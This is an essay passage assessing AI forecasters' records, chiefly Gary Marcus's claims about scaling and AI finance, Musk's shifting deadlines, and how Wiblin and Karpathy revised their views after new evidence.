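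In February 2025 Marcus wrote that "pure scaling has not worked", meaning that companies had not reached AGI just by adding data and chips, and seemed unlikely to do so soon. This is a narrower claim than the title of his 2022 article, but not a new one, since the article had already questioned scaling. His wording did become more certain, however. In 2022 he said the trend might not last, while in 2025 he wrote, "I always knew it couldn't last forever." He may have been privately sure all along, but anyone who remembers only the later sentence will think his 2022 forecast was bolder than it was.

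Some of his evidence in 2025 didn't show whether AI progress had stalled. He pointed out that Musk's company had used 15 times as much computing power for Grok 3 as for Grok 2, yet he got an answer from Grok 3 describing an earthquake in Montana that never happened. That error was a good reason to distrust the model, but he would have had to give both models the same questions to learn whether the extra computing power had been wasted.

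Marcus had raised financial doubts about AI long before AI shares fell in November 2026. In August 2023 he asked whether generative AI might be a financial dud. Soon afterward he argued that companies using similar techniques and data would struggle to stay ahead of one another. He expected OpenAI to lose its lead and price wars to make it hard to profit. In February 2025 he added, "Expect a major correction, possibly soon."

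| Original claim | What happened | His later account |
|---|---|---|
| 2022: deep learning is hitting a wall | The best models still use deep learning and kept improving | 2025: pure scaling has failed |
| 2022: scaling laws might not last | Returns from larger training runs alone fell | 2025: he always knew they would not last |
| 2022: benchmarks miss comprehension | Open, because researchers have no agreed test | 2026: models are still unreliable |
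| 2023: OpenAI will not keep its lead | A rival overtook it within about six months, and the lead has changed often since | 2026: competition is higher |
| 2023: generative AI may be a financial dud | Sales grew quickly, but lasting profits remain rare | 2026: right about the economics, wrong about how long valuations would last |

His forecast about competition was the best of these. It was specific and came true quickly, although OpenAI has since regained the top score several times. He also deserves credit for doubting that larger training runs would be enough when many in the industry were sure they would be.

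By November 13, 2026, Marcus was writing almost entirely about money. He began his record with the 2023 essay and didn't revisit whether deep learning had hit a wall. That is natural in an article about finance, but a reader could easily mistake falling share prices for proof of the claim in his 2022 title. He allowed that models might be improving, though perhaps not fast enough to justify the trillions invested. He also wrote that nobody would be surprised if AI-written code had caused a large Microsoft outage, but he offered no evidence that it had.

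Marcus made most of his case beforehand. He separated scaling from comprehension in 2022 and began warning about finance in 2023, so neither subject was an excuse he found after a prediction failed. He says he always thought investors' psychology would determine when the boom ended. But in 2025 he told readers to expect a correction, "possibly soon", and his concession that valuations lasted much longer than he expected suggests that he had a rough date in mind.

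Marcus gives his opponents' forecasts less time than his own. As an example of the optimism behind scaling, he quoted Musk's forecast that AI would probably be smarter than any one person around the end of 2025. In February 2025, ten months before that deadline, he declared that scaling had failed. He had evidence for this claim, including disappointing models. But by November 2026 he had given his own financial forecast more than three years, and optimists could reasonably ask for the same patience.

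Marcus lost only some of his confidence. He admitted that he had misjudged the timing before, writing that his sense of the market "could once again be wrong", but in the same article he said that the economics "obviously never made sense". His new forecast relied partly on the change of management at Nvidia, which the board reversed ten days later. He also warned that Anthropic's stock-market listing could be in jeopardy, but it went ahead that month. If AI companies do go bankrupt, Marcus will have been right about their finances, but he would still need separate evidence that capabilities had stalled.

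### Optimists who move their deadlines

Optimists use the "only late" defense at least as often, and a simple calculation helps to judge it. Suppose a company says that a product is R years away and has pushed the date back by s years in each past year. Every year then brings the date only 1 − s years closer, so if the pattern continues,

actual wait = R / (1 − s)

If a product is supposedly two years away but its release date slips by six months every year, it will take four years to arrive. If the date slips by a full year every year, it will never arrive.

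In 2015 Musk called driverless cars an almost solved problem, and in 2019 he still put a large robotaxi service about a year away. An honest correction would have lengthened the estimate or lowered the odds. In 2024 he again set a short deadline, predicting AI smarter than any person by the end of 2025, so the earlier misses don't seem to have made him more cautious. By most definitions, no model met that description by then.

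A skeptic who writes every year that AI "is hitting a wall" also postpones the implied date by a year each time, because that date is always the present.

Forecasters who predicted driverless cars too early can reasonably say they were only wrong about the date, because the cars now carry passengers, but a forecaster whose predicted event hasn't begun has no comparable evidence. An executive who blames regulators for a delay has a fair case only if his forecast named their approval as a condition and the car itself already worked well enough.

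I. J. Good postponed his forecast more honestly. Between 1962 and 1970, he increased his predicted wait from 16 years to 24 and added a margin of ten years on either side. He was still too optimistic, but he had become less sure, as a forecaster should after learning that a problem is harder than it looked.

### Changing one's mind in public

Some forecasters admit they were wrong instead of defending their predictions. In early 2026, when other people were also pushing back their estimates for AGI, Rob Wiblin, who hosts a podcast for the career-advice organization 80,000 Hours, concluded that AI development was in a slump. Twyman reports in *Daily AI Report from D.C.* that within months Wiblin said on the podcast that he had been wrong. Wiblin thought the turning point had been Claude Opus 4.5, which programmers began to trust with much more of their work over December.

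He gave reasons others could check. Anthropic's revenue was growing at a rate that would multiply it by 85 in a year. METR's measure of task length had been doubling every seven months but was now doubling every four, which over two years means a 64-fold increase instead of an 11-fold one. He also cited Anthropic's Mythos model, which seemed to bring six months of progress in three.

Wiblin passes the confidence test only if he also became more cautious about quick judgments. He had gone from expecting a slump to expecting a surge in a few months, and someone who overreacts to one quarter's news can overreact to the next. Twyman adds that progress later seemed to return to its earlier trend. Admitting the change may also have carried fairly little risk for Wiblin, because 80,000 Hours encourages people to work on the dangers of advanced AI, and its audience probably welcomed hearing that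 he now took rapid progress more seriously. A writer whose subscribers pay for skepticism would risk more by announcing the same change.

In October 2025, Andrej Karpathy, a programmer and founding member of OpenAI, was dismissive of what AI produced and put AGI about ten years away. That December, after trying the new coding agents, he wrote that they were transforming his profession and that programmers were writing less and less of the code themselves. He could change his mind about AI coding and keep the ten-year forecast, because an agent can be very good at programming and still be far from matching people at everything else.

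Karpathy responded to new evidence within a few months, as did Ryan Greenblatt and Ajeya Cotra, who revised their forecasts in opposite directions after new measurements. He had an advantage over most people who predict a stall because he could test the new agents on his own work. Someone who doubts that AI will ever understand the world has no similar test and can stay unconvinced for years without ignoring any particular result.
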